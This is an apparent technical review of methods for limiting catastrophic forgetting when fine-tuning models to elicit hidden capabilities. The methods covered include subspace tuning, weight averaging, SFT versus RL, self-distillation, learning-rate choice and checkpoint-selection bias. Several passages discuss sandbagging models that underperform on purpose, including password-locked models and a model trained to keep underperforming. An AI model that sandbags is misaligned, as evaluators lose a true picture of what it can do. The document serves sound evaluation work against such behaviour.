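A small test compared ordinary fine-tuning with subspace tuning by training Qwen2.5-0.5B for 60 steps on eight short completions, such as the capital of France and the opposite of "hot". The model must have known most of these already, so the test resembles elicitation. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's loss on four unrelated sentences by 13.0 nats per token, which effectively destroyed the model. With subspace tuning, the model learned the eight completions equally well, and its loss on the unrelated sentences rose by only 0.13 nats per token.

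The larger experiments used Qwen3-8B and averaged the results over four subjects, including science and medicine.

| Training | Target accuracy | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 81.0% |
| Ordinary SFT | 75.8% | 37.6% |
| Subspace tuning | 75.7% | 79.6% |
| Subspace tuning, directions recomputed every 10 steps | 79.5% | 74.9% |

In a separate run with five passes through the science data, ordinary SFT reached 76.1% on science, the target task, and subspace tuning reached 85.4%. Someone who used only SFT would have underestimated the score achievable with the same demonstrations by at least nine points. Forgetting may explain much of the difference, though subspace tuning may also have reduced overfitting.

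These results probably understate how well ordinary SFT can do, because the researchers used the same learning rate for both methods without tuning it for each. When they varied the rate on the finance questions, SFT's best target scores came at the lowest rate and were higher than any that subspace tuning reached. In Qwen2.5-7B, which doesn't write out long reasoning, subspace tuning halved the drop after training on tool use, from 11.3 to 5.6 points, but made no difference after training on science.

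Subspace tuning needs access to the weights but no old data. It adds about 1.5% to the time of each training step. Recomputing the directions every 10 steps raises this to 38%, or about 5% if eight processors share the work.

### Averaging with the starting weights

Evaluators can also let training run freely and then move the weights partway back:

W = (1 − α) · W_starting + α · W_trained.

Weight interpolation mixes the starting model's weights with the trained model's weights in a proportion set by α. An α of 1 gives the trained model, and an α of 0 gives the starting model. The method requires both sets of weights but no data or further training.

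Averaging the starting and trained weights can remove a larger share of the forgetting than of the learning because losses tend to curve. Suppose the old loss is lowest at the starting weights, the new loss is lowest at the trained weights, and each rises with the square of the distance from its lowest point. Averaging the two sets of weights equally then removes 75% of the forgetting and only 25% of the learning. Han and colleagues found a similar result in Qwen2.5-0.5B after training on Korean with 1% replay, where equal averaging removed 81% of the forgetting and 30% of the learning.

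Weight averaging also did well in an earlier comparison with replay. In *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Model Tuning*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama 2 assistant with 7 billion parameters on a second set of instructions, which lowered its average score on general tests from 51.9% to 45.2%. Averaging the weights brought the score back to 51.0%, while replay brought it to 48.1%. A method that favors weights where small changes do little harm reached 52.2%. This method takes more computation per step, so the researchers gave it half as many passes through the data, and the shorter training may explain part of the benefit.

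Averaging may not change a hidden capability as smoothly as it changes the loss. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of a right answer from 2% to 90%, and that averaging moves the logarithm of the odds in a straight line between the two models. At the halfway point, the probability is about 30%, and at α = 0.8 it is about 73%. The halfway model would keep most of its general abilities, but most of the capability would be hidden again. Evaluators don't need to rely on the straight-line assumption, because they can make several averages with little compute, run the target test on each and see where the score is highest.

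### Repairing the weights after training

Some newer methods try to separate the useful part of the weight change from the harmful part. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) treat the change in each weight matrix as a few strong directions that carry the new skill, plus noise that built up during training. They break the change into its singular directions and delete those whose strength is below a threshold, which for a square matrix is about 2.86 times the median strength. The method needs only the weights from before and after fine-tuning, and it takes minutes on one processor for small models.

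One study fine-tuned two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, separately on each of seven tasks and gave every resulting model nine other tests. Of the 126 results, 30 fell by at least 3 points and 55 rose by at least 3. The damage was often concentrated on one test. After training on medical questions, for example, the Qwen model fell from 93.0% to 1.1% on GSM8K. The repair recovered 81% of the losses on average and kept 73% of the incidental gains, while simple averaging recovered 76% and kept 56%.

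For an evaluator, the difference between averaging and the repair is small. Both kept about 97% of the fine-tuned model's score on the target task, and averaging did better than the repair on most of the Llama models. The 97% is a share of the whole score, so it understates how much of the gain from fine-tuning was lost. If fine-tuning raises a score from 60% to 70% and the repair lowers it to 68%, the model has kept 97% of the score but lost a fifth of the gain. The repair would also delete a hidden skill's contribution if training had spread it over many weak directions.

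Other repairs train the model further. Chavan and colleagues tested one that trains the damaged model to match the starting model, using KL divergence. In a model fine-tuned on pathology questions, this raised the general average from 34.7% to 73.7% and lowered the target score from 80.4% to 77.6%. It recovered none of the lost general performance in a model fine-tuned on finance.

HyperRepair, the added network described earlier, restores general abilities but is unlikely to correct a capability score. Tang and colleagues trained it to apply its correction to general prompts and switch it off for prompts from the fine-tuned model's own domain, which is how it kept 99.5% of the domain score. But if forgetting has lowered the score on the target test, the error remains because the correction is switched off there. HyperRepair also requires other models fine-tuned from the same original; Tang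 and colleagues used nine.

### What the methods need and what they cost

Han and colleagues tested several of these methods on Qwen2.5-0.5B, again by teaching it Korean. The last two columns compare each method with ordinary full fine-tuning. The result for averaging comes from the separate run with 1% replay.

| Method | Needs besides the demonstrations | Forgetting prevented | Learning lost |
|---|---|---|---|
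| Squared weight penalty, λ = 100 | Stored starting weights | 64% | 15% |
| KL penalty on the new text, β = 0.1 | Starting model running alongside | 97% | 95% |
| LoRA | Nothing, and it saves memory | 12% | 27% |
| Smaller updates to the output layer | Control of the training algorithm | 70% | None |
| Averaging halfway | Both sets of weights | 81% | 30% |
| EWC | Old data or a substitute | Not tested | Not tested |
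| KL penalty on general text | General text and the starting model | Not tested | Not tested |
| Deleting weak directions | Both sets of weights | Not tested | Not tested |

The method with smaller updates changes one Adam setting so that the optimizer no longer enlarges tiny updates to the output layer. It did best here because Korean text leaves out so much of the old vocabulary. When Han and colleagues trained three models on ordinary English instructions, the method prevented only 6% to 15% of the forgetting, so it would probably help little in most elicitation runs.

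Teaching a language takes much more new information than elicitation does, so LoRA and the weight penalty may hinder elicitation less than the table suggests. This is less likely to be true of the KL penalty on the new text, because it penalizes the change in behavior whether the model learned the skill or already had it. None of these comparisons involved a hidden capability. An evaluator could first test a method on a password-locked model, using the planned settings, to see how much of the known performance gap remains.

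Most of these methods also require control over the training code or the weights. An evaluator who can only upload examples to a company's fine-tuning service lacks that control, but can still mix the starting model's own answers to general prompts into those examples, which works much like a KL penalty on those prompts.

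## Training on the model's own outputs

An evaluator can also reduce forgetting by training the model on its own answers, as RL does. In most comparisons, RL has damaged other abilities much less than SFT. But if a capability is well hidden, the model may give almost no good answers for RL to reinforce.

### How the two losses differ

In their simplest forms, the two losses are:

SFT loss = −log π(y), averaged over answers y from the demonstrator

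RL loss = −A(y) · log π(y), averaged over answers y from the model itself

Here π(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y, and the advantage A(y) measures how much better y scored than the model's other answers to the same question.

The SFT and RL losses differ in who writes the answers and in how they treat bad ones. SFT only raises the probability of answers, while RL also lowers the probability of some. Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.25. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus that average, which is 0.75 for a right answer and −0.25 for a wrong one. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the RL method in most of the studies below, works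 roughly this way.

*RL's Razor* tested whether forgetting depends on where the training answers come from or on whether training also makes bad answers less likely. It compared four methods on science questions. Two trained on the model's own answers and two on outside answers, and one method in each pair also made bad answers less likely. Models trained on their own answers retained more with either method. Chen and colleagues got a similar result with REINFORCE, an older RL method without an advantage estimate. It improved Llama 3.1 8B less than GRPO did on MMLU (8.6 points compared with 14.6), but neither method caused any forgetting.

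### Why RL tends to stay close

In its main experiments, *RL's Razor* trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. For mathematics and chemistry, the SFT demonstrations came from stronger models. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between target score and retention that RL and SFT could each reach. As the target score rose, the average on six retention tests, including MMLU and IFEval, hardly changed with RL but fell with SFT, most steeply after training on mathematics.

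The explanation starts from the fact that a question can have many acceptable answers. The researchers illustrated this with a small network that learned to recognize clothing and label handwritten digits. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit, and any odd digit for an odd one. They then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

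Suppose the network sees a 4 and gives each of the five even labels a probability of 18% and each odd label 2%. RL rewards all the even labels equally, so it can reach perfect accuracy by raising each to 20%. In one of the SFT runs, the demonstrations labeled every even digit "0", which would push "0" from 18% to 100% and eliminate the other four even labels. Both networks would be perfectly accurate, but KL(trained ‖ starting) would be 0.11 for RL and 1.71 for SFT.

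The perfectly accurate model closest to the starting model drops the wrong answers and keeps the right ones in their original proportions. Its distance from the starting model is −log p₀, where p₀ is the starting model's probability of being right. *RL's Razor* proves that RL with a right-or-wrong reward reaches this solution for an idealized class of models, though real neural networks don't fully meet the assumptions.

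If closeness protects old abilities, SFT should do as well as RL when given the right demonstrations. The researchers tested this by calculating the closest perfectly accurate probabilities for each digit image and drawing SFT labels from them. SFT on these "oracle" labels caused less forgetting than RL did. Nobody can calculate such labels exactly for long written answers, but Chen and colleagues found a similar effect in language models, where SFT on answers collected during an RL run caused only slightly more forgetting than RL.

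The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, also predicted how much a model forgot. In the digit experiment, a curve based on KL(starting ‖ trained) explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%. In the language models, the KL curve explained 71%. Evaluators could use this relationship to estimate the damage without testing any old abilities.

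### Fresh answers and old ones

Chen and colleagues compared SFT and RL on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their SFT demonstrations were correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, SFT raised its MMLU score by 11.1 points but lowered its performance on other tasks by 38.5 points, while RL raised the MMLU score by 14.6 points with no drop on other tasks. When they trained on instruction following, SFT produced a larger gain than RL (25.2 points compared with 18.4) but also a much larger drop on other tasks (27.8 compared with 3.4). SFT would therefore have worked better for an evaluator who wanted only a high instruction-following score.

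SFT on the starting model's own correct answers, sampled once before training, often did no better than SFT on the larger model's answers. For Llama 3.2 1B trained on MMLU, the drop was 34.6 points with its own answers, 28.9 with the larger model's and 0.3 with RL.

That is surprising, because the starting model's correct answers are a sample from the perfectly accurate model closest to it, much like the oracle labels. But the trained model moved far from the starting model, with a KL divergence of 39.3, compared with 4.1 for RL. Thinking Machines suggests that small sampling errors build up during training. Any finite sample differs a little from the model's true probabilities, so the first updates move the model slightly, and the remaining answers no longer quite match what it would now produce. The company found that even training Qwen3-32B on its own unfiltered answers made it worse at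 following instructions, at any practical learning rate.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, SFT on new answers that the model generated at the start of each pass through the data matched or beat ordinary SFT on the target task, with little or no forgetting. An evaluator who can grade answers but has no RL system could therefore sample answers from the model, keep the correct ones, train on them for one pass and repeat.

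Chen and colleagues used a simulation to explain why RL causes less forgetting than SFT. One bell curve represented old knowledge and another represented behavior on the new task. SFT covered the new task partly by taking probability away from the old curve, which lost 0.12 of its overlap with the original knowledge. RL moved the second curve to the new task and left the old one largely intact. When the model had only one curve, RL caused slightly more forgetting than SFT (0.70 compared with 0.64), so the explanation depends on the model already having separate behaviors for different tasks.

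The simulation may also favor RL. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that the SFT version was fitted only to data from the new task, while the RL version was fitted to a mixture that included the old behavior. The SFT version also used a learning rate 15 times as high, because it failed to learn the new task at the lower rate.

### How far to trust KL as a warning

Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship between KL and forgetting than *RL's Razor* did. Across 18 runs with two small models, the correlation was 0.52, or an R² of about 0.27 for a linear fit.

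Part of the difference comes from combining three tasks whose KL values are on very different scales. RL on an arithmetic task reached a KL of 71 without any forgetting, while SFT on instruction following had a KL of 61 and a drop of 26 points. The correlations calculated separately for each task from the published figures are 0.75, 0.90 and 0.90. But with only six runs per task, these mostly reflect the contrast between RL, which had low KL and little forgetting, and SFT, which usually had more of both. In four of the six comparisons between the two kinds of SFT, the model with the larger KL forgot less.

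Other results are mixed too. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* reports that helpfulness and safety scores fell as KL grew after training on school mathematics, though less in larger models. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) found that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model kept more of its earlier abilities after SFT followed by RL than after SFT alone, even though its KL was larger. But they describe measuring KL on the retention tasks, so this result doesn't directly test the claim about KL on the new task.

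There is a mathematical reason to expect KL on the new task to be unreliable. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, proved that

loss of reward on an old task ≤ B · √(H · KL / 2),

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum answer length in tokens, and KL is the average divergence per token on the *old* task. KL on the new task can stand in for it only if the two tasks are similar enough. The limit is also loose. For answers of up to 100 tokens and rewards between 0 and 1, a KL of 0.0002 per token guarantees a loss of at most 10 points, but a KL of 0.02 guarantees nothing.

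An evaluator can reasonably use KL to compare runs of the same model on the same task and to decide which ones to examine first, but KL can't replace a retention test.

### Is it the model's own text or the learning rate?

SFT and RL runs often differ in how strongly they update the model, as well as in where the training text comes from. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of update strength by training on the starting model's correct answers at two learning rates, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵. The lower rate caused less forgetting, but the target score stayed lower even after ten passes through the data instead of two. They concluded that SFT has to trade target performance against forgetting.

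Joshi and colleagues reran the comparison using the larger model's answers and found a much smaller trade-off. They lowered the learning rate and reduced the batch size from 128 to 16 or 32, which gave the model four to eight times as many updates per pass through the data. Each cell in the table shows the gain on the target task followed by the drop on other tasks, in points.

| Model and target task | SFT, higher rate | SFT, lower rate | RL |
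|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 9.3 / 33.0 | 12.1 / −0.6 | 12.0 / 1.2 |
| Llama 8B, instruction following | 22.6 / 25.9 | 18.2 / 1.6 | 21.4 / 2.0 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 4.3 / 24.0 | 6.2 / 2.7 | 8.7 / 0.1 |
| Llama 1B, instruction following | 26.3 / 20.8 | 24.6 / 3.9 | 21.6 / 0.3 |

Well-tuned SFT retained as much as RL with the 8-billion-parameter model, but less than RL with the smaller model. The extra updates may explain why a low learning rate worked better in this study than in Chen and colleagues' test, although the two studies also used different training answers.

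A more controlled experiment suggests the same. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained small Llama models to match the token probabilities of larger ones, and varied only the source of the text on which they compared the two. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the average score on seven other tests changed by at most 1.3 points, whatever the source. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, it fell by 11 to 14 points. But the larger models came from the same family, so their text was probably closer to what the small models would write than typical demonstrations would be.

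Training on the model's own text did help the small models solve harder versions of an arithmetic task than those they had trained on. This could matter for elicitation because evaluators face a similar gap when their demonstrations are easier than the test.

Studies of larger models and longer training still usually find that RL causes less forgetting than SFT, but RL can cause some. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B on mathematics. SFT lowered scores across a broad range of other subjects, while RL raised some and lowered others. The SFT learning rate was 50 times the RL rate, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from the method. The source of the SFT demonstrations, a larger Qwen model, also seems to have mattered. After SFT, the Gemma model got worse at everything outside mathematics, while the Qwen model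 improved on some tests of knowledge and planning.

Luo, Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model on five visual reasoning tasks in sequence. With GRPO, the model averaged 59.3% accuracy when tested on each task right after training on it, and 48.5% when tested on all five at the end. With SFT, its average fell from 62.8% to 40.3%. In robotics, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that models trained on successive tasks forgot little with RL but forgot catastrophically with SFT.

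RL's advantage over SFT at commonly used settings is well supported, but researchers still disagree about how much of it comes from training on the model's own outputs. An evaluator with good demonstrations may need only careful SFT at a low learning rate.

### Distillation on the model's own answers

On-policy distillation gives a model feedback on every token, whereas RL gives it one score for a whole answer, which may be thousands of tokens long. The model being trained (the student) writes an answer. A second model (the teacher) then calculates its own probability for each token in that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), NVIDIA used more than ten specialized teachers this way for Nemotron 3 Ultra, and the Qwen3 developers reported better results than RL at about a tenth of the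 computing time.

Thinking Machines used the method to repair forgetting. The Qwen3-8B model described earlier, which it had trained on a mixture of company documents and chat data, had fallen from 85% to 79% on IFEval. Thinking Machines then distilled this model on chat prompts, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher. The model's IFEval score rose to 83%, and its score on questions about the documents rose from 36% to 41%.

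An evaluator could try the same repair after elicitation fine-tuning, using the starting model as the teacher and prompts unrelated to the target test. If the starting model is sandbagging, however, it would be a bad teacher on prompts that resemble the test, because the fine-tuned model could learn to sandbag again, as it could from replayed answers.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduced self-distillation fine-tuning, which uses demonstrations and needs neither a separate teacher model nor a reward. The teacher is a copy of the model that has the demonstration in its prompt. The student, the model being trained, gets only the question and generates its own answer, and training moves its token probabilities toward the teacher's. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's.

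This suits elicitation quite well, because even a wrong answer from the student gets useful feedback at each token. But the teacher can pass on only what the demonstration in its prompt brings out. Taylor and colleagues' model Cedar might be a poor teacher for itself, because its builders had trained it to keep underperforming under many prompts.

When Joshi and colleagues chose the settings for both methods with retention in mind, self-distillation did clearly better than SFT on bar exam questions, with a gain of 26.7 points and a drop of 5.4, while SFT had a gain of 23.3 and a drop of 9.9. The two did about equally well on science and tool use. Self-distillation took about 1.9 times as much computation to train, and both methods caused severe forgetting at high learning rates.

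This method may be a poor choice for reasoning models. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method on five reasoning models, giving the teacher extra information such as the solution to the problem. Accuracy on competition mathematics fell by up to 17% in relative terms, equivalent to a drop from 60% to about 50%. An evaluator who used this method to elicit mathematical ability could hide some of it.

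### When good answers are rare

Suppose a model gets a type of question right once in 10,000 tries. The chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

In *RL's Razor*, each batch had 64 answers to each of eight questions, or 512 in all. At this success rate, a batch has about a 5% chance of containing a right answer. In the other 95%, every advantage is zero and the reward doesn't change the model. The first success takes 10,000 answers on average, or about 20 batches. For a 95% chance of seeing one, the evaluator needs about 30,000 answers, or 59 batches. At 2,000 tokens per answer, that is about 60 million tokens.

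Progress can be much faster after the first success. If each success doubled the success rate, the second would take another 5,000 answers on average and the third another 2,500, so the whole search would take about 20,000 answers, half of them to find the first right one. An evaluator who gave up after ten batches would have a 60% chance of never seeing a right answer. The target score would then be unchanged and the retention tests would show no forgetting, the same results as if the model lacked the capability.

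Evaluators can estimate the success rate before training. If 1,000 answers contain no successes, the rate is probably below 0.3% and could be zero. It also helps to look for easier questions, because success rates can vary widely between questions. If the model succeeds 1% of the time on one question in a hundred and never on the rest, its average success rate is one in 10,000, but a batch of 500 answers to the easier questions would contain about five right ones. Training on those might then raise the success rate on the harder questions.

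The case that RL will cause little forgetting is also weaker when the model rarely succeeds at the start. If the starting model's success rate is p₀, the closest perfectly accurate model is −log p₀ away in KL divergence. That is about 0.5 nats at a 60% success rate, which Llama 8B had on MMLU in Joshi and colleagues' experiments, and 9.2 nats at one success in 10,000. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, RL also began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from anything the model already did. Much of the evidence that RL causes little forgetting comes from tasks that models could already do fairly often, so it may not apply to a well-hidden capability.

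RL can even make some correct answers rarer. Cheng and colleagues often found that training improved a model's accuracy on a single attempt but reduced the share of problems it could solve at least once in 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. Across six sets of questions, the Qwen model used an average of 3.24 different approaches per question before RL and 2.66 after. But on BoxNet, a task the Qwen model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised its accuracy from 3.8% to 9.9% on one attempt and from 34% to 51% in 1,024 attempts. An evaluator who cares about what a model can do in many attempts should therefore give the starting model many attempts too.

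### A few demonstrations before RL

A short round of SFT can make good answers common enough to turn up during RL. If it raises the success rate from one in 10,000 to one in 20, a group of 64 answers has a 96% chance of containing at least one correct answer. With groups of five, which Chen and colleagues used, the chance is only 23%, so larger groups still help. The demonstrations don't have to be very good, because RL can then favor better answers. As described earlier, training first on a few mediocre answers often made RL faster on password-locked models.

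The demonstrations have to bring out the hidden behavior at least occasionally. In Roger's addition experiment, SFT on short sums was not enough. After SFT, an evaluator should sample answers to the target questions and count the successes. If none succeed, more varied or more difficult demonstrations will probably help more than a longer RL run. In *Bringing Capabilities in Distribution via Relevance-Masked Self-Distillation*, Feng and Vaid (2026) used self-distillation for company-specific tasks because SFT tended to cause catastrophic forgetting and RL made little progress when the model never succeeded.

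RL may also undo some of the damage from the SFT stage. Rojas Nunez and colleagues identified the attention heads that their starting model relied on for chemistry questions. The model still relied on about 52% of them after SFT, and on about 68% after SFT followed by RL. It also did better on tests of earlier abilities after RL than after SFT alone. However, the researchers tested only one small model and didn't train a copy with RL alone, so the result doesn't show how much forgetting the demonstrations had caused.

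## Short training runs, choice of checkpoint and checks for damage

An evaluator can also limit forgetting by training less. "Less" can mean fewer examples, fewer updates, fewer passes through the data or a smaller learning rate, and a run can be short in one of these ways and long in another. The number of updates is

updates = examples × passes / batch size,

and the distance the weights can travel depends roughly on the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate. One demonstration repeated 64 times gives 64 updates. A single pass through 10,000 examples in batches of 16 gives 625, so at a tenth of the learning rate it could move the weights about as far.

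Using few examples mainly limits what the data can teach, which makes it easier to argue that training elicited a skill the model already had. Using few updates or a small learning rate limits how much the model changes, and therefore how much it can forget. Using few passes over the data limits how well the model learns the demonstrations, and is often a poor way to shorten training.

### The case for a small learning rate

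In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on about 10,000 worked medical calculations at two learning rates. The general score in the table averages results on tests of instruction following, school mathematics and, for the Qwen models, programming.

| Model | Medical score, rate 10⁻⁶ | General score, rate 10⁻⁶ | Medical score, rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | General score, rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
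|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5% | 62.0% | 54.6% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8% | 78.4% | 57.8% | 54.3% |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.9% | 67.3% | 55.1% | 26.6% |

On average, models trained at the lower learning rate scored 2.4 points lower on the medical test and 31 points higher on the general ones. But the runs were long, lasting up to 20 passes, or about 12,600 updates, and at the lower rate Gemma reached its best medical score only around the twelfth pass.

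Lin and colleagues also derived a limit on forgetting. If training improves the target loss by Δ in steps of size λ, the loss on old data rises by at most

k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ,

where k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink only the second term, so even an extremely low learning rate doesn't guarantee zero forgetting. They also found that the largest safe step is proportional to 1/√s, where s is the number of tokens in a demonstration that the model finds improbable. A worked solution with 100 such tokens would need steps one fifth the size of those for an answer with four. This fits their finding that models trained on bare labels tolerated the higher rate better than models trained on reasoning.

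A learning rate that suits full fine-tuning can be far too low for LoRA. At both rates in the table, LoRA's average medical score was less than half that of full fine-tuning. The rate can also be too low for full fine-tuning. When Lin and colleagues trained a coding model on mathematics, the best rate was 5 × 10⁻⁶, and the mathematics score was lower at a tenth of that rate.

### When a small rate falls short

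Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, found a much larger drawback to a small learning rate. They taught models facts about invented authors. For the small-rate runs, they picked the highest rate that kept average forgetting below 2 points. The last column gives the average change on four general tests, in points.

| Model and training | Questions about the authors | General tests |
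|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 53.5% | – |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary SFT | 83.5% | −9.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, small rate | 65.8% | −1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, adaptive rate | 83.3% | +0.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, none | 52.8% | – |
| Llama-3-8B, ordinary SFT | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, small rate | 69.5% | −1.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, adaptive rate | 84.3% | −1.2 |

With the small learning rate, Qwen improved only about 40% as much as it did with ordinary SFT. A small learning rate, like a strong KL penalty, can therefore preserve existing capabilities very well but produce a misleadingly low target score.

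The runs with a small learning rate may have ended too soon. They had at most five passes, or about 1,100 updates, less than a tenth as many as Lin and colleagues' longest runs. They were also meant to teach the models new facts. A small rate should be less of a handicap when the model already has the skill, but an evaluator can check by continuing the run until the target score stops rising.

The adaptive method, called FINCH, changes the rate during training. Prashant and colleagues proved that, for small steps, the forgetting caused by one update is at most roughly proportional to

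η · √L,

where η is the learning rate and L is the loss on the current batch of examples. With a fixed rate, this limit is highest at the start, when the demonstrations are least familiar. FINCH therefore sets η in proportion to 1/√L. At a loss of 4 it uses a quarter of the rate that it uses at a loss of 0.25, with a cap so that the rate can't grow indefinitely.

The proof covers a simpler training algorithm than the one used in the experiments, and it doesn't show that this schedule is the best. FINCH also only partly protected calibration. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between a model's stated confidence and whether it was right, got worse by 14.7 points with ordinary SFT and by 9.1 with FINCH.

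FINCH still trains on every token, whereas Lin and colleagues' method gives less weight to tokens the model rates as improbable. In this experiment, their method brought Qwen to only 62.5%. Giving improbable tokens less weight could also be a problem in elicitation, because the tokens that a sandbagging model rates as improbable may be the ones that would bring out its hidden ability.

### Why many passes over little data can work

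Repeating one demonstration dozens of times worked well in the contest described earlier, even though it seems likely to cause overfitting. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) tested repetition on pretrained models with long reasoning demonstrations in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*. Every run in the table had 51,200 updates. Token accuracy is the share of tokens in the training answers that the model ranked first, and the test score is the average across two competition mathematics sets and GPQA.

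| Passes × examples | Olmo3-7B, token accuracy | Olmo3-7B, test score | Qwen3-4B, token accuracy | Qwen3-4B, test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 51,200 | 75.7% | 17.2% | 76.6% | 8.4% |
| 8 × 6,400 | 92.2% | 36.5% | 96.1% | 29.1% |
| 16 × 3,200 | 98.0% | 38.5% | 99.9% | 25.7% |
| 128 × 400 | 100% | 38.4% | 100% | 12.4% |

Much of the gain probably came from models learning to finish their responses. They completed 24% of responses after one pass, compared with 89% after 32 passes. This helps explain why Olmo scored 11.5% on GPQA after one pass, far below the 25% expected from guessing.

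Kopiczko and colleagues don't fully explain why repetition helps, but they suggest it may elicit abilities the pretrained model already had. Another of their results supports this. Olmo did about as well when trained only on demonstrations that ended in wrong answers as when trained only on ones that ended in right answers. After 16 passes through 400 examples, it scored 29.3% on GPQA with the wrong demonstrations and 23.4% with the right ones. Wrong solutions can show a model how to reason at length and then give an answer, but they are a poor source of correct mathematics or science.

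The SFT loss also limits the damage from repetition. Its push on a token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. This factor is 0.8 at p = 0.2 and 0.01 at p = 0.99, so repeating a demonstration the model has already learned has little effect. New examples keep introducing unfamiliar tokens, which change the weights in new directions. Consistent with this, repeating 200 examples many times lowered Olmo's MMLU score less than the same number of updates on new examples. The MMLU test only compared the probabilities of the answer options, so it is weak evidence about damage to the model's writing.

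The protection is only partial, in part because Adam enlarges small updates. Qwen3-4B's score fell to less than half of its peak when training continued long after the model had memorized the examples.

### When to stop

In early stopping, the evaluator regularly tests the model on questions held out from the training data and keeps the checkpoint that scores best. Training usually ends once the score has not improved for a set number of tests.

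The checkpoint with the lowest loss isn't always the best one. *Instruct-SkillMix* (2024) describes a Mistral model whose loss on held-out examples was lowest after the second pass through the training data, but whose answers to 100 held-out instructions were best after the eleventh. Kopiczko and colleagues also saw held-out loss rise while test scores improved. They recommend watching token accuracy on the training data instead, and stopping when it approaches 100%. This takes almost no extra work and needs no held-out demonstrations, which helps an evaluator who has only one demonstration.

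Stopping at the first fall in a score can also be a mistake. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned pretrained models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long reasoning. Scores on several other subjects fell early in training, then rose above their starting level. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model got worse at following instructions after one pass through the data, but after eight passes its IFEval score was 68.9%, up from 64.2% before training, and its GPQA score had risen from 44.1% to 63.3%.

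Not every model recovered. A 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse, and a 20-billion-parameter InternLM model ended 4 points below its starting IFEval score. When Ren and colleagues doubled the learning rate, kept it constant and trained for 16 passes, scores fell broadly late in the run, even in mathematics. Response length gave some indication of a model's stage in this process. Responses were longest when scores were lowest, shortened during the recovery, and lengthened again when training went too far.

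These runs used far more data than most elicitation would, so a run on a handful of demonstrations may have no dip. But it is safer to save checkpoints, let the run continue past the first decline and choose afterward. Most training schedules lower the learning rate toward the end, so a checkpoint from the middle of a long run differs from the final model of a run half as long. If the best checkpoint is in the middle, a new run planned to end there may do better.

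### How choosing a checkpoint inflates the score

The highest score among several checkpoints tends to be higher than that checkpoint's true accuracy. Suppose an evaluator tests 10 checkpoints on 100 questions each, and each checkpoint's true accuracy is 50%. Their scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 points. If their errors are independent, the highest of the 10 scores will be about 1.54 standard deviations above the true accuracy on average, so the evaluator will report about 58%.

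With 400 questions, the standard deviation is 2.5 points and the reported score falls to about 54%. Trying more options raises it. If the evaluator tests five prompts on each of the 10 checkpoints, the best of the 50 scores will be about 61% on 100 questions.

Real checkpoints from one run usually show less inflation because they have similar weights and answer the same questions, so their scores tend to be too high or too low together. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.8, the best of the 10 checkpoints would score about 53% instead of 58%.

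Measurements of how much selection inflates scores vary widely. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes choosing checkpoints on half of a set of 100 prompts and testing them on the other half, across 200 random splits. The results were within 0.3 points of the reported scores. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) describes a program that repeatedly chose the best candidate over 19 rounds. The program overstated the total gain by an average of 10.8 points with the smallest selection sets and 1.8 points with the largest.

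A second held-out set removes this error. The evaluator chooses the checkpoint and prompt on one set of questions, then tests only that combination on the other and reports the second score. Good luck on the first set doesn't carry over to new questions, so the second score is no longer too high on average. With 100 questions, it is still uncertain by about 10 points either way. This works only if the evaluator doesn't choose again after seeing the second score.

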